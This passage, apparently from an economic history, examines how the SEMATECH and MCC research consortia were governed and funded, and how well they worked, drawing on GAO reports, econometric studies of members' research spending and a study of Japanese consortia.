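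MCC Ventures also created a legal risk for the consortium. Its first outside partner was RTB Technology, whose co-founder had developed a way of stacking chips. The chip manufacturer Staktek sued RTB and MCC, alleging that RTB was using Staktek's trade secrets. Nobody accused MCC's employees of direct involvement, but a jury awarded more than $26 million against MCC because it had formed a joint enterprise with RTB. MCC and Staktek later settled for an undisclosed amount. John McRary, who replaced Fields, closed MCC Ventures and wanted to return to the founders' plan of borrowing researchers from the members.

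### SEMATECH's boards and committees

SEMATECH's board set general policy and chose the chief executive. An executive technical advisory board set broad research priorities, and smaller technical boards advised on particular projects. Everyone on these technical boards came from member companies, according to CSIS. GAO thought SEMATECH worked well because its members led it and their senior executives actively oversaw it.

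Equipment suppliers had much less say, although SEMATECH's choice of projects could decide which of them survived. They formed their own organization, SEMI/SEMATECH, which GAO reported had 138 members in 1992 and one voting seat on SEMATECH's board. The two organizations' boards also met together every quarter.

SEMATECH kept a master list of current and possible projects, with the manager, schedule and performance targets for each. The list had 56 projects by early 1990. The board and the executive technical board reviewed it, and member companies could comment on it. In December 1989, for example, managers surveyed the members and then gave packaging and silicon materials a lower priority.

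MCC's members could each choose their own projects, but SEMATECH's members all paid for the same programme. A member that disliked part of it had to persuade the others or leave, and leaving required two years' notice. Webre (1990), in *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, warned that members with conflicting aims may settle for mediocre projects that everyone can accept. The most advanced firms would then do their more ambitious research in-house, and the consortium would prevent less duplication than its founders had hoped.

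### The Defense Department's role

The Defense Department supplied about half of SEMATECH's money but had no vote. It delegated oversight to DARPA, whose programme manager attended board meetings but could only give an opinion. DARPA and SEMATECH signed a memorandum in May 1988 that set no technical goals and required only that SEMATECH write an annual operating plan in consultation with the Secretary of Defense and the federal advisory council. Congress had also limited the department's power to change the research programme.

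SEMATECH received the money as grants, which gave it more freedom than ordinary defence contracts with fixed tasks and deadlines would have. CSIS argues that a contract with targets set years in advance would very likely have broken up the consortium, because the members changed their research plans so soon.

The government still had some protection against misuse of its money. According to GAO, the department paid in quarterly instalments, and only after the accounting firm Price Waterhouse certified that SEMATECH had received an equal amount from its members.

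Although DARPA had no vote, it also had influence because it could hold back the next payment. In late spring 1988, when SEMATECH still had no permanent chief executive, DARPA told the board to appoint one or lose its funding, according to a timeline in Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*. Noyce took the job that year. Webre reported that DARPA officials had also made SEMATECH promise specific technology by specific dates, and that the Defense Department had urged it to do more research outside Austin. GAO found that both sides were satisfied with DARPA's oversight.

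Benzmiller thought the government had given up too much control and received no tangible return, because it could not direct SEMATECH towards research it wanted, such as specialized chips and advanced lithography. There was some return, since Mayer reported that the National Security Agency used SEMATECH's technology in building a new chip plant. But members chose problems that they shared, and the government had to pursue its other interests through separate programmes. DARPA accepted this division, paying for its own research in areas that SEMATECH left out and keeping the consortium informed about it.

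### Dues and the 50:50 split

Each SEMATECH member paid 1 percent of its previous year's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The table shows what three made-up companies would have paid.

| Annual chip sales | 1% of sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $0.6 million | $1 million | 1.7% |
| $800 million | $8 million | $8 million | 1.0% |
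| $5 billion | $50 million | $15 million | 0.3% |

The smallest members paid the least money but the largest share of their sales, because the minimum raised the rate for companies with sales below $100 million. The maximum lowered the rate for those with sales above $1.5 billion.

Without a maximum contribution, the largest company in the table would have paid $50 million, half of the roughly $100 million that all the members together had to raise each year. It might then have refused to join, or expected to run the consortium.

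IBM and AT&T, among the largest members, supplied chip technology and staff as well as dues. Webre thought they could be generous because they made chips mainly for their own computers and telephone equipment. They did not compete with the other members in selling chips, and they would gain if better machines made chips cheaper. About a third of SEMATECH's members were in this position. Webre doubted that many other industries had such companies, which would make SEMATECH hard to copy.

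The minimum payment was also defensible, because even the smallest member had access to the whole programme. For $1 million it could use the results of about $200 million of research a year. That was about $200 of research for every dollar it paid, compared with about $13 for a company paying the maximum.

But a small company could use only part of this research, and using it cost extra. Digital Equipment's policy was to spend a dollar on technology transfer for every dollar it put into a consortium, according to a magazine report that Mayer cited. If the companies in the table did the same, the smallest would spend a total of $2 million, or 3.3 percent of its sales, while the largest would spend 0.6 percent. Dues therefore understate how much harder it was for small companies to benefit.

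The even split between members and government was also only approximate, because members could recover some of their dues by including them in overhead costs on government contracts. GAO found that at least two members had charged part of their contributions this way, which was legal but, as GAO pointed out, indirectly increased the government's support for SEMATECH. If a member paid $10 million in dues, which the Defense Department matched, and then recovered $2 million through its contracts, the government would have paid $12 million of the $20 million, or 60 percent.

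Matching still benefited the research because, as Webre noted, companies are less likely to choose irrelevant projects when they are spending their own money. Matching also let the government rely on the companies' judgement about which technology was worth developing.

### The Cypress complaint

T.J. Rodgers founded Cypress Semiconductor, a chip maker that never joined SEMATECH. In The Wall Street Journal's *Semiconductor Subsidies Tried and Failed*, Rodgers complained that SEMATECH's board had set the dues so high that Cypress could not afford them. He considered SEMATECH's equipment programme even more harmful, because it made non-members wait an extra year for new machines.

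A year's delay can do serious damage, because a company that can't get the best machine when it builds a factory may have to use an older one for years. Taxpayers also helped pay to develop these machines, which some American companies could not buy straight away. SEMATECH usually covered 20 to 40 percent of a development project's cost, and about half of SEMATECH's money was federal, so the federal government paid perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the cost.

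SEMATECH put its members first because equal access would have let outsiders free-ride on the members' dues. Webre described the members' privilege as a right of first refusal. Suppliers still owned the technology, so they could sell the machines more widely later. SEMATECH's rules also allowed it to license its own patents to non-members, though it had not yet done so when Semiconductor Digest described the rules.

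These points are a better reply to the general complaint about early access than to Cypress's complaint. According to Mayer, the public was supporting SEMATECH on the understanding that its technology would go to American firms first. Limits on what suppliers could do with the technology were one way to ensure this. But a delay for all non-members affected Cypress as much as any Japanese company. SEMATECH could have limited the delay to foreign buyers, although American companies would then have had less reason to join.

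Rodgers was not neutral, and he was using the case to argue against the chip subsidies that Congress passed in 2022. The dues were also not equally heavy for all smaller companies, because one with sales just over $100 million paid the same 1 percent as a medium-sized member. But Cypress was probably not the only company that disliked the terms. In the National Research Council's book, Gordon Moore said he was disappointed that essentially no new American companies had joined, even though the number of chip companies had grown rapidly.

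### Engineers on loan

SEMATECH's members lent it the kind of people that MCC's members had kept for themselves. In its early years SEMATECH had 650 to 700 employees, about 220 of them on loan from members. These assignees usually stayed 6 to 30 months. They made up a larger share of the technical staff, about 60 percent by 1992.

Members chose carefully whom to send to Austin. One company considered seven applicants for each person it sent. Companies paying millions of dollars in dues wanted the people they sent to learn as much as possible. Losing a top engineer was harder for a small company, which had fewer of them.

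Assignees helped to develop technology and also kept the member companies informed about it. Those working on lithography, for example, made sure that the members' lithography engineers received the information they needed. When assignees returned to their companies, they knew how the technology worked and often had enough standing to persuade colleagues to use it. This reduced two of MCC's main problems, because members had people who understood the results and wanted them used.

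Many assignees had little experience managing budgets, and some promoted favourite projects from their own companies that had little to do with SEMATECH's plans. In response, SEMATECH created an investment council of senior executives that reviewed and approved every project under published guidelines. In early 1989, rapid hiring and changes in the programme also left some assignees with work they had not expected. SEMATECH then planned assignees' rotations around particular projects.

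Members differed in how well they brought assignees back. Mayer found that IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments had done so successfully. Three early returnees to Advanced Micro Devices did less well, and the trade press reported that they had left because of problems with their jobs. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, William Spencer, Noyce's successor, said that returning engineers needed a promotion, a bonus or some other recognition. Otherwise they tended to go to competitors, who knew how good they were, and the member could lose the knowledge it had paid for.

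The industry kept the assignee system when it formed the International 300mm Initiative in 1995 to prepare for larger silicon wafers. Assignees held about 90 percent of the new consortium's technical positions, according to Ham and colleagues.

### How wary engineers came to share

Good engineers on loan from member companies did not necessarily talk to one another. Spencer recalled one whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", advice that would have kept the engineers from learning anything from each other if every member had followed it.

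Spencer thought attitudes changed once engineers saw how much their companies' problems overlapped. Moore said that before SEMATECH, fear of antitrust law had kept the companies from discussing their work except at certain conferences, and that once they could talk, they wasted less research on duplication and dead ends.

Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, studied the change more systematically by observing and interviewing people at SEMATECH and reading the consortium's records. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from patterns in their material instead of starting with a hypothesis to test.

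Their account begins with disorder and ambiguity. Member companies had different expectations, and nobody was sure what cooperation between such strong rivals would involve. A "moral community" then developed, in which people and companies contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate return. IBM and AT&T, for example, donated chip technology. Over time, new habits and formal structures made cooperation more routine.

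A consortium probably can't rely on exact exchange, in which each company reveals something only when it receives something of equal value. Engineers often can't judge what knowledge is worth until they have heard it, so someone has to share first. Assignees worked together for up to two years, which probably gave them time to notice who listened without sharing.

Browning and colleagues studied one consortium that survived, so their work cannot show how often such a community forms or whether it is enough for success. SEMATECH's shift in focus to equipment in the same period also made sharing easier, so the changes in attitudes and focus probably reinforced each other.

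### Protecting secrets and spreading results

SEMATECH still needed formal rules as well as trust, and its first attempts to agree on them with equipment suppliers nearly stopped the development programme. The two sides could not settle who would own jointly developed technology, and only three contracts were in place by the end of June 1989. SEMATECH then began to negotiate rights case by case, depending on how the parties shared the costs and how strong the supplier was in its market. It signed five contracts in the following quarter and nine in the next.

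Suppliers generally kept the technology, but Webre found that they might have to return SEMATECH's money if they failed to deliver or if a foreign company bought them. The refund discouraged suppliers from taking the money and then selling the results to a foreign rival. It could also make it harder for a struggling supplier to find a buyer, because often only foreign companies were interested.

Patents followed a different rule. In general, the inventor's employer owned the patent, so a member kept the rights to what its assigned employees invented. This gave companies another reason to send inventive people. The owner could earn money by licensing the patent to outsiders, but it could not grant a licence that excluded other members. Every member had helped pay for the research and received a free licence to use the patent.

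Members also learned from one another through what SEMATECH called blind benchmarking. Each company supplied about 50 measures of its performance and saw everyone's results, but could identify only its own. One member found that it paid more for electricity than any of the others, and used the figures to get a lower rate from its supplier. This worked because members could use the comparison without knowing which competitor was best.

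Companies also worried about what members did with SEMATECH's secrets outside the consortium. Micron complained about Texas Instruments' joint venture with Hitachi, a Japanese competitor. In 1989 SEMATECH's board reviewed how members protected the consortium's information and found their procedures generally satisfactory. But the board was judging its own members, and companies with foreign partnerships had little reason to demand strict rules.

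SEMATECH spread most of its knowledge through personal contact. By early 1990 it had received more than 140 visits from members' technical staff, held more than 150 workshops, seminars and advisory meetings, and circulated 200 technical documents. Teams from Austin regularly visited member companies to find out what they needed and help them use the results. SEMATECH also explained its decisions to suppliers that had lost bids for contracts, so they could learn what chip makers wanted.

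One of SEMATECH's first successful transfers was the design of its own factory. It had built the Austin plant in 32 weeks, and gave members detailed engineering data for building a similar one. Six members planned to use the information in new or improved factories. Others could not use much of it because they worked at a different technical level. IBM already made chips with features of 0.8 microns, while Rockwell's were 1.8 microns. By the time Rockwell caught up, the information would be out of date. Texas Instruments was advanced enough, but its new memory plant in Italy used methods and equipment from Japan.

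## Measuring whether the consortia worked

In the early 1990s American chip makers won back much of the market share they had lost to Japan. SEMATECH had opened in 1988, so its supporters gave it part of the credit. Checking this requires knowing how the industry would have done without SEMATECH, which nobody can observe. After SEMATECH's first four years, the National Academies thought a definitive assessment was still impossible. Later researchers had more data but faced the same difficulty, because several other changes were helping American chip makers around the same time.

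### Other causes of the American recovery

| Change | When | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger yen | From 1985 | Japanese chips and machines cost more in dollars |
| US–Japan chip trade agreement | 1986 | Less competition from cheap Japanese chips |
| Move from memory to processors | From the mid-1980s | Faster growth in the chips that American firms made best |
| Korean competition in memory | Late 1980s and 1990s | Japanese firms lost sales of their main product |
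| Japan's slump | From the early 1990s | Japanese firms had less money for new factories |

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, thought that the exchange rate, the trade agreement and the move to processors might explain most of American chip makers' recovery. The timing supports their view. The chip makers' profits began to improve in 1988, but SEMATECH did not finish its first complete chips until March 1989. Its research therefore cannot have started the improvement, though it could have helped later.

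Intel shows how much the move to processors mattered. It gave up DRAMs in the mid-1980s to concentrate on microprocessors. By 1995 it was the world's largest chip maker, with sales of $13.6 billion, according to Ham and colleagues. Their figures imply total sales of about $61 billion for American firms and $52 billion for Japanese firms. Without Intel, the American total would have been about $47 billion, and Japan would still have been ahead. Intel's membership in SEMATECH may have lowered the cost of making its processors, but Intel already led in processors before the consortium was founded.

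Korean firms also affected the comparison between the United States and Japan. Samsung, Hyundai and LG sold $16.2 billion of chips in 1995, and Samsung alone ranked fifth in the world. When a Korean firm took a memory customer from a Japanese one, Japan's market share fell even if American firms sold no more than before. A chart that shows the United States overtaking Japan therefore exaggerates how much American firms improved.

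The market for chip-making equipment is a better test of SEMATECH's influence, because the consortium spent most of its money there. In 1980 the nine largest equipment firms were all American, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). American suppliers then regained the lead. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore pointed out that this happened just as SEMATECH was beginning to make progress. He credited many factors but was sure SEMATECH had played a part.

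The timing of the equipment suppliers' recovery is consistent with SEMATECH having helped, but the same alternative explanations apply. A stronger yen raised the price of a Nikon stepper, and American chip makers with growing profits could buy more machines from their usual suppliers. American suppliers also did not recover in lithography, where SEMATECH made its largest bet.

Moore also argued that the government's investment of about $850 million in SEMATECH had been a very good one, because Intel was by then paying more than that in taxes every quarter. But Intel would have paid much of this tax anyway, because it earned its profits mainly from processors. The comparison would support Moore's conclusion only if SEMATECH had caused a substantial part of those profits.

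### What happened to members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow tried to separate SEMATECH's effect from these industry-wide changes by comparing members with non-members. A stronger yen helped both groups, so a difference that appeared between them after 1988 might be due to SEMATECH. They collected the accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993 and looked mainly at research spending as a share of sales.

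| Average research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 points |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 points |

Members' research spending as a share of sales rose by 3 percentage points less than non-members'. But many non-members were new firms, which often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each firm's usual level of spending, its age, its spending in the previous year and conditions in the industry that year. They then estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales.

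The dollar estimate is based on 1991, when the SEMATECH members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent 10.6 percent of that on research. If SEMATECH had lowered that share by 1.4 percentage points, they would have spent 12 percent without it, or about $300 million a year more.

Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of how SEMATECH might change its members' total spending. It could raise spending by committing members to research that they would otherwise have left to one another, or lower it by letting them share work that each had been doing separately. They concluded that the fall in spending supported the second explanation.

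A simple version of their model shows why sharing could save so much. Suppose fourteen equal members each pay 1 percent of their sales and the government matches it. SEMATECH's budget then equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If each dollar of SEMATECH's research replaces θ dollars of a member's own, the member's total research spending, including its dues, falls by

28θ − 1 percent of sales

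A fall of 1.4 percent requires θ to be only about 0.09, which means a dollar spent in Austin would have to save each member about nine cents. The figure is this low because fourteen members could save that amount at once.

The study was less conclusive about whether members became better at making chips. Their profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales compared with those of non-members, but the difference was smaller and less certain when Irwin and Klenow measured profits against assets. They found no clear effect on investment. Members' productivity grew faster after 1988 while that of non-members did not, but the figures varied too much from year to year to attribute the difference to SEMATECH. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* reported that the study had found no evidence of higher research productivity, which is true but could mislead, since the data were too noisy to show whether there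 was an effect.

Another weakness is that the sample included only six of the fourteen members: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. It left out companies such as IBM, AT&T and Motorola because semiconductors were not their main business. Firms had also chosen whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the adjustments missed.

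Even a perfect comparison would measure only the difference between members and non-members. Until late 1991, SEMATECH made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members the machines it had helped develop. If the delay hurt non-members, members would look better without having gained anything. If non-members learned from SEMATECH's work, the comparison would understate its benefits.

### How reliable the $300 million figure is

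Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found serious errors in the published results. The tables showing research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were swapped. One of the main estimates, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been a fall of 0.01. They could not reproduce most of the published margins of error. Of the 71 firms, 12 did not make semiconductors.

They then removed firms that did not belong, added others and extended the data to 1998. The table gives their estimates of how membership changed research spending as a share of sales, in percentage points. Each margin is about two standard errors, so the true effect could easily be zero where the margin is larger than the estimate.

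| Firms and period | All firms count equally | Larger firms count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow's 71 firms, to 1993 | 0.0 ± 1.1 | −1.5 ± 1.0 |
| Makers of a broad range of chips, to 1993 | −0.2 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.8 |
| Broad and specialized chip makers, to 1993 | −0.7 ± 1.2 | −1.5 ± 1.2 |
| Makers of a broad range of chips, to 1998 | +1.2 ± 1.5 | −2.3 ± 2.2 |
| Broad, specialized and design-only firms, to 1998 | −6.5 ± 7.2 | −3.7 ± 2.4 |

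The evidence for a fall comes almost entirely from the right-hand column. If the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion, the first row implies a saving of about $320 million a year when larger firms count for more, and almost nothing when all firms count equally. Giving larger firms more weight makes sense for estimating total dollars, but it makes the result depend on a few companies.

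More data did not settle how SEMATECH affected its members' spending. Its programme changed several times, so its effect probably changed too. When Flamm and Wang allowed for this and used a method that better handles the influence of the previous year's spending, none of their estimates was statistically significant. Their paper concluded that SEMATECH had reduced members' spending somewhat, if the estimates could be believed at all, whereas Flamm had told the National Research Council's symposium that the effect was approximately zero.

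Flamm and Wang also looked at suppliers that cooperated with SEMATECH. These firms generally seemed to spend a little more on research, but again the effect could have been zero. Flamm also pointed out that nobody had established how members recorded their SEMATECH dues, which is a problem for all such comparisons. If some companies left the dues out of their research spending, bookkeeping could explain part of the apparent fall.

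### Why lower spending can be good or bad

Even if the $300 million figure is correct, we can't tell from it whether members were doing less research or only paying less for it.

A consortium can reduce its members' research spending by ending duplicate work or by weakening competition between them, and their accounts would look the same in both cases. Suppose four chip makers each spend $10 million testing the same machine and $10 million on a project of their own, or $80 million in all. If they form a consortium and test the machine once, for $10 million, their total spending falls to $50 million and they still have all the same results. If the consortium's members instead keep testing the machine separately but drop three of their own projects because they feel less pressure to get ahead of one another, their spending also falls to $50 million, but three projects are lost.

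To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know which projects the companies had stopped and why. Irwin and Klenow asked all fourteen current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets, but only five replied. Three said their total spending had not changed, and two said they had spent less because their research had become more efficient. These answers favour the benign explanation, though five companies are too few to settle it, and a company is unlikely to admit that it has been trying less hard.

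An increase would be just as hard to interpret. It might mean members had taken on valuable research that nobody would pay for alone, or that the consortium had added projects of little use. Sharing the cost of groundwork can also lead members to start new projects of their own. Flamm and Wang added that if sharing made chip making more profitable, new firms might enter the industry and do research too.

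The same uncertainty affects the argument over public money. Irwin and Klenow reasoned that companies do not need a subsidy to stop duplicating research, because stopping saves them money. Klenow told Reason that SEMATECH was not worth the government's support. Flamm and Wang replied that even when no rival learns from a company's research, society can benefit from it more than the company does, because customers may pay less for a better product than it is worth to them. The companies might also have failed to organize themselves. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the symposium's session on SEMATECH, thought the consortium would probably not have formed without the government, whose involvement made most companies feel they could not risk being left out.

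### Returns on projects and Intel's $300 million

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan took a more direct approach in 1996. They estimated what members had gained from a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993 and expressed the result as an internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the gains would just cover the costs. Their method measures the benefit of actual research, which company accounts cannot do.

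The estimated rate of return depends heavily on which projects and whose money the calculation includes. A hypothetical project that costs $10 million and saves members $6 million in each of the next two years has a rate of return of 13 percent. If the consortium also spent $2 million on a project that produced nothing, the return on the two together is zero. If the government paid half the cost of the first project, the members' return on their own money from that project alone is 85 percent. A sample of completed projects could miss expensive failures such as GCA, the stepper maker in which SEMATECH invested $75 million, according to CSIS. Link, Teece and Finan estimated returns to members only, so their study did not show whether the benefits to the public justified the government's spending.

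Few consortia have had even this much scrutiny. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, explained that both consortium managers and member companies expected evaluations to lack rigour. The worry is reasonable, but a company that thinks it cannot measure the benefits still has to decide each year whether to pay its dues.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Intel, which supposedly saved $300 million on dues of $17 million. Irwin and Klenow traced the claim to an article by Peter Burrows in *Electronic Business* of May 18, 1992, and reported more carefully that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for investing about $17 million a year.

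The popular version compares savings that apparently built up over several years with the cost of a single year. If Intel had paid $17 million a year for four years, it would have spent $68 million and saved about three to four times as much, not eighteen times. That would still be an excellent return, but it rests on what Intel itself believed it had saved, and it is hard to tell how much yields would have improved anyway as its engineers gained experience. Intel was also one of the largest members, and a smaller one would have had fewer wafers on which to save money.

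John Horrigan's 1996 doctoral thesis, which Flamm and Wang summarize, used share prices to look for benefits to SEMATECH's members. If investors think a new technology will make a company more profitable, its share price should rise when they hear about it. Horrigan found that SEMATECH's technical announcements clearly raised the value of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard. The announcements had little effect on members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices.

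This pattern makes economic sense, because competition may force chip makers to pass a shared saving on to their customers, while a company that uses its own chips keeps it. It also weakens Irwin and Klenow's comparison, because their sample left out the members that seemed to gain most. Horrigan found some evidence that non-members gained too. But share prices reflect only what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about a technical announcement.

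### What GAO and the members concluded

GAO followed SEMATECH more closely than any other outside body did. It explained in 1992 that Congress required it to review the annual audit of the consortium's accounts, and that a House committee had asked it for yearly reports on the programme. GAO's staff could check budgets and schedules and interview the companies involved.

In a 1991 GAO survey, executives at most member companies said they were generally satisfied with SEMATECH. They found it most useful for improving and evaluating equipment, designing factories and controlling the defects that lower yields. Several companies had begun to buy more American equipment as a result. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) identified equipment suppliers as the main beneficiaries and concluded that a consortium of this kind can improve an industry's technological position. GAO was unsure whether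 anyone could repeat the success in another industry.

GAO also criticized the original plan, saying SEMATECH might have done better if it had studied the decline of American suppliers more thoroughly at the start and chosen a mission it could afford. These criticisms are more reliable than a general verdict on the industry, because GAO could compare SEMATECH's plans with what it later did. GAO's reviews had no comparison group, so they could not show how far the suppliers would have recovered without help.

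The most convincing evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that they kept paying for it, and contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. Flamm and Wang considered this the only certain evidence about SEMATECH, since a substantial number of companies must have thought it worth its full cost. It is good evidence that later projects benefited those members. But it is weaker evidence about the federally funded years, when SEMATECH did different work, and no evidence about the companies that had already left.

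### How to judge MCC

It is easier to judge MCC by who used its results. Nobody could judge it by the recovery of American computer makers, because its members' main business collapsed during the same years.

Patent counts are a poor measure of a consortium's success, since a patent on a method that no member adopts counts as much as one that every member uses. Licences and spin-offs are better evidence, because someone outside the research group has decided to put money into the result. Katherine Hammer's Evolutionary Technologies was the first company to spin off from MCC. Another, Tamarack Storage Devices, was working on a way to store data in a crystal with a laser. MCC paid for its first year and then lost interest. Two more spin-offs, Corporate Memory Systems and Pavilion, were forming by about mid-1990.

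These companies showed that MCC could produce technology worth selling, but not that its members recovered the money they put in. Hammer's company had sales of about $10.5 million in its first two full years, roughly what MCC spent in two months. MCC's members would have received only a small part of those sales through licence fees.

Some of MCC's own research did reach users. By the mid-1990s many corporate clients were using its handwriting-recognition software, according to Texas Monthly, and MCC had written programs that searched the Internet and built a directory of what they found. It was also helping Texas connect the computer networks of its state agencies. These results were useful but fell far short of the new generation of computers that MCC's founders had in mind.

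Members' opinions of MCC were mostly unfavourable. Honeywell's Leonard Weisberg thought his company had wasted its $16 million, though he credited MCC with "a couple of singles, and maybe even a double". NCR had tried harder than most members to use MCC's research, but Roy Kuntz, a former NCR official, thought the early programme had been too general. Members also showed their dissatisfaction by paying less, and MCC's annual revenue fell from a peak of $70 million to about $40 million. Some of this decline was due to members' own financial trouble, so it overstates their dissatisfaction.

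Craig Fields tied employees' pay to satisfaction ratings from MCC's customers, so that researchers who neglected the members' projects to work on their own companies would get smaller bonuses. The ratings evidently did not solve the problem, because the board still decided that spin-offs were distracting MCC from its main work.

Texans had their own reasons to consider MCC a success. Former governor Mark White thought the publicity alone had been worth what the state spent to attract it. Nearly the same team that recruited MCC later brought SEMATECH to Austin, and many chip makers and suppliers followed. Companies also formed more than 200 other consortia after MCC, according to the IC2 Institute's description of Gibson and Rogers's book. Both effects may have been valuable, but MCC's members had not paid their dues to develop Austin or to encourage other consortia. Since a consortium's backers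 can want different things from it, each backer should say in advance what it wants.

### Evidence from Japanese consortia

Studies of SEMATECH and MCC can't show which features of a consortium matter, because each had only one design at a time. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), compared about 145 Japanese consortia that started between 1980 and 1992 with some government involvement.

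They measured results by counting patents. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office helped them match each consortium's goals to particular patent classes. They then counted the patents each member took out in those classes before, during and after the project, and did the same for similar companies that had not taken part. To check quality, they also counted the companies' US patents, since a Japanese firm would usually seek US patents only for its more promising ideas.

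Patenting in the target fields rose among both members and non-members after a consortium began, though it rose more among members. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have given the consortium too much credit. In the strictest comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between companies and projects, membership raised American patents by only about 5 percent, but the increase was statistically significant and it lasted.

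Members' advantage levelled off four to eight years after a project began, when most projects were ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that companies were holding back their best ideas. Until 1990, patents from joint research often belonged to the consortium, so a company could keep a discovery for itself by holding it back until the project ended. Companies may also have needed time to develop what they had learned.

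The comparison of different designs was more informative.

| Feature of the consortium | Relation to members' patenting |
|---|---|
| Members worked on similar technology | Higher, in almost every test |
| Research was more basic | Higher |
| Members sold in the same markets | Often lower, but not in the strictest tests |
| Research was centrally organized | No clear relation |
| Members came from many industries | No clear relation after allowing for other features |
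| Budget was larger | Little or no relation |

Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar two companies' technology was from the patents they held in each field. If company i holds f_i1 patents in the first field, f_i2 in the second and so on, its similarity to company j is

T = (f_i1 f_j1 + f_i2 f_j2 + …) / √[(f_i1² + f_i2² + …)(f_j1² + f_j2² + …)]

The similarity T between two companies is 1 if they divide their patents among fields in the same proportions and 0 if they have no field in common. A company with 30 patents on lithography and 40 on etching has a similarity of 0.96 to one with 40 on lithography and 30 on etching, but 0 to one that patents only software. In one of the main tests, a consortium whose members were one standard deviation (0.21) more similar than average had roughly 14 percent more growth in American patents.

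The study used data on 591 products to measure competition separately from shared technology, counting how often two members sold in the same market. This matters because companies can use the same technology to sell different things. The results fit the theory that joint research works best when members can learn a lot from one another and lose little by doing so. They also help explain SEMATECH's advantage over MCC, whose members had much less technology in common.

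Basic research may produce more patents and still disappoint members who want something to sell, which could explain why this finding seems to conflict with MCC's experience. A patent shows that a company has discovered something, and MCC's trouble usually began after that, when its members had to turn a discovery into a product. Branstetter and Sakakibara also relied on company managers to rate how basic each project was, and had these ratings for only 53 consortia in this part of the study.

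The result on budgets may mean that money cannot rescue a badly designed consortium, but it may also reflect inaccurate spending figures, which would make money appear to matter less than it does. Branstetter and Sakakibara knew only each project's total budget and had to assume that its members spent equal amounts every year. Companies also ran their own parallel research when a technology looked promising, and nobody recorded what this cost.

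### What to measure from the start

Most of these studies had to use data collected for another purpose. A new consortium can collect much better data if its members agree on what to measure before they begin.

| Question | What to record | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Has members' work improved? | A few technical measures from every member | At least a year before joint research begins |
| Would it have improved anyway? | The same measures from non-members, or from work the consortium does not touch | At the same time |
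| Has joint work replaced duplicate work? | Members' own projects on the subject, and the reason each one stops | Before joint research begins |
| Was the money well spent? | The cost and result of every project, including those that fail | When the consortium approves the project |
| Does anyone use the results? | A named user at each member, and the date of first use | When the consortium approves the project |
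| Do outsiders gain or lose? | When non-members can get a result, and at what price | When the first result is ready |

Technical measures are better than market share, because exchange rates and trade agreements have less effect on them. Moore recalled that in American chip makers' early comparisons with Japan, American factories got 80 to 90 percent of wafers safely through the production line, while Japanese factories got 98 percent. A consortium that set out to close this gap could have measured its progress every few months. SEMATECH's blind benchmarking shows that rivals can exchange such figures without revealing which company each one comes from.

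Finding a fair comparison is harder. If all members get a new tool at once, nobody can tell whether it improved their work or they were improving anyway. But a consortium often cannot supply everyone at once. If eight members want a machine and the supplier can deliver only four in the first six months, the consortium could choose the first four members by lot and compare their yields with those of the other four. The other four would wait six months, and all eight would learn whether the machine was worth buying. Comparing eight factories would reveal only a large effect, so the consortium should repeat the exercise with other tools.

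The consortium also needs measures that members can't easily manipulate. The Japanese companies could improve their own patent record by delaying an application until a project ended. Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness, because the managers who answer them are often the ones who persuaded their company to join. A consortium can instead ask each member which results it used last year and what it stopped paying for because of them, and have an outside auditor check a sample of the answers.

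Members and government should agree on how much improvement would justify continuing, and on a date when members will have to pay the full cost themselves. SEMATECH faced this test after almost nine years. A new consortium could apply it sooner by asking members to pay the full cost of any project they want to extend. The government might still have reason to support research that mainly benefits outsiders, but it would then know it was paying for their benefit and could ask for evidence that they received it.

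## Keeping rivals together over time

SEMATECH lasted 28 years and MCC 18. Companies founded both in response to Japanese competition. After that threat faded, members had to keep deciding whether the research was still worth the dues, and they often disagreed.

### Why three founders left SEMATECH

SEMATECH's first five-year charter ran out in 1992, and three founding members left that year. LSI Logic announced its departure in January, followed by Micron and then Harris.

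Harris and LSI Logic had joined SEMATECH to improve their own manufacturing methods, and did not get the returns they expected once it shifted its focus to equipment suppliers. SEMATECH spent about 48 percent of its 1991 budget on outside research, mainly at suppliers, and was using only about 60 percent of its Austin plant, according to GAO. Bill George, a Motorola executive who became SEMATECH's chief operating officer in 1991, said the consortium had seriously considered closing the plant. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991), he described carrying a notebook with a page headed "Reasons we should have a fab" (a chip factory). LSI Logic could also learn about manufacturing through a 1985 joint venture with Kawasaki Steel to build a factory in Japan.

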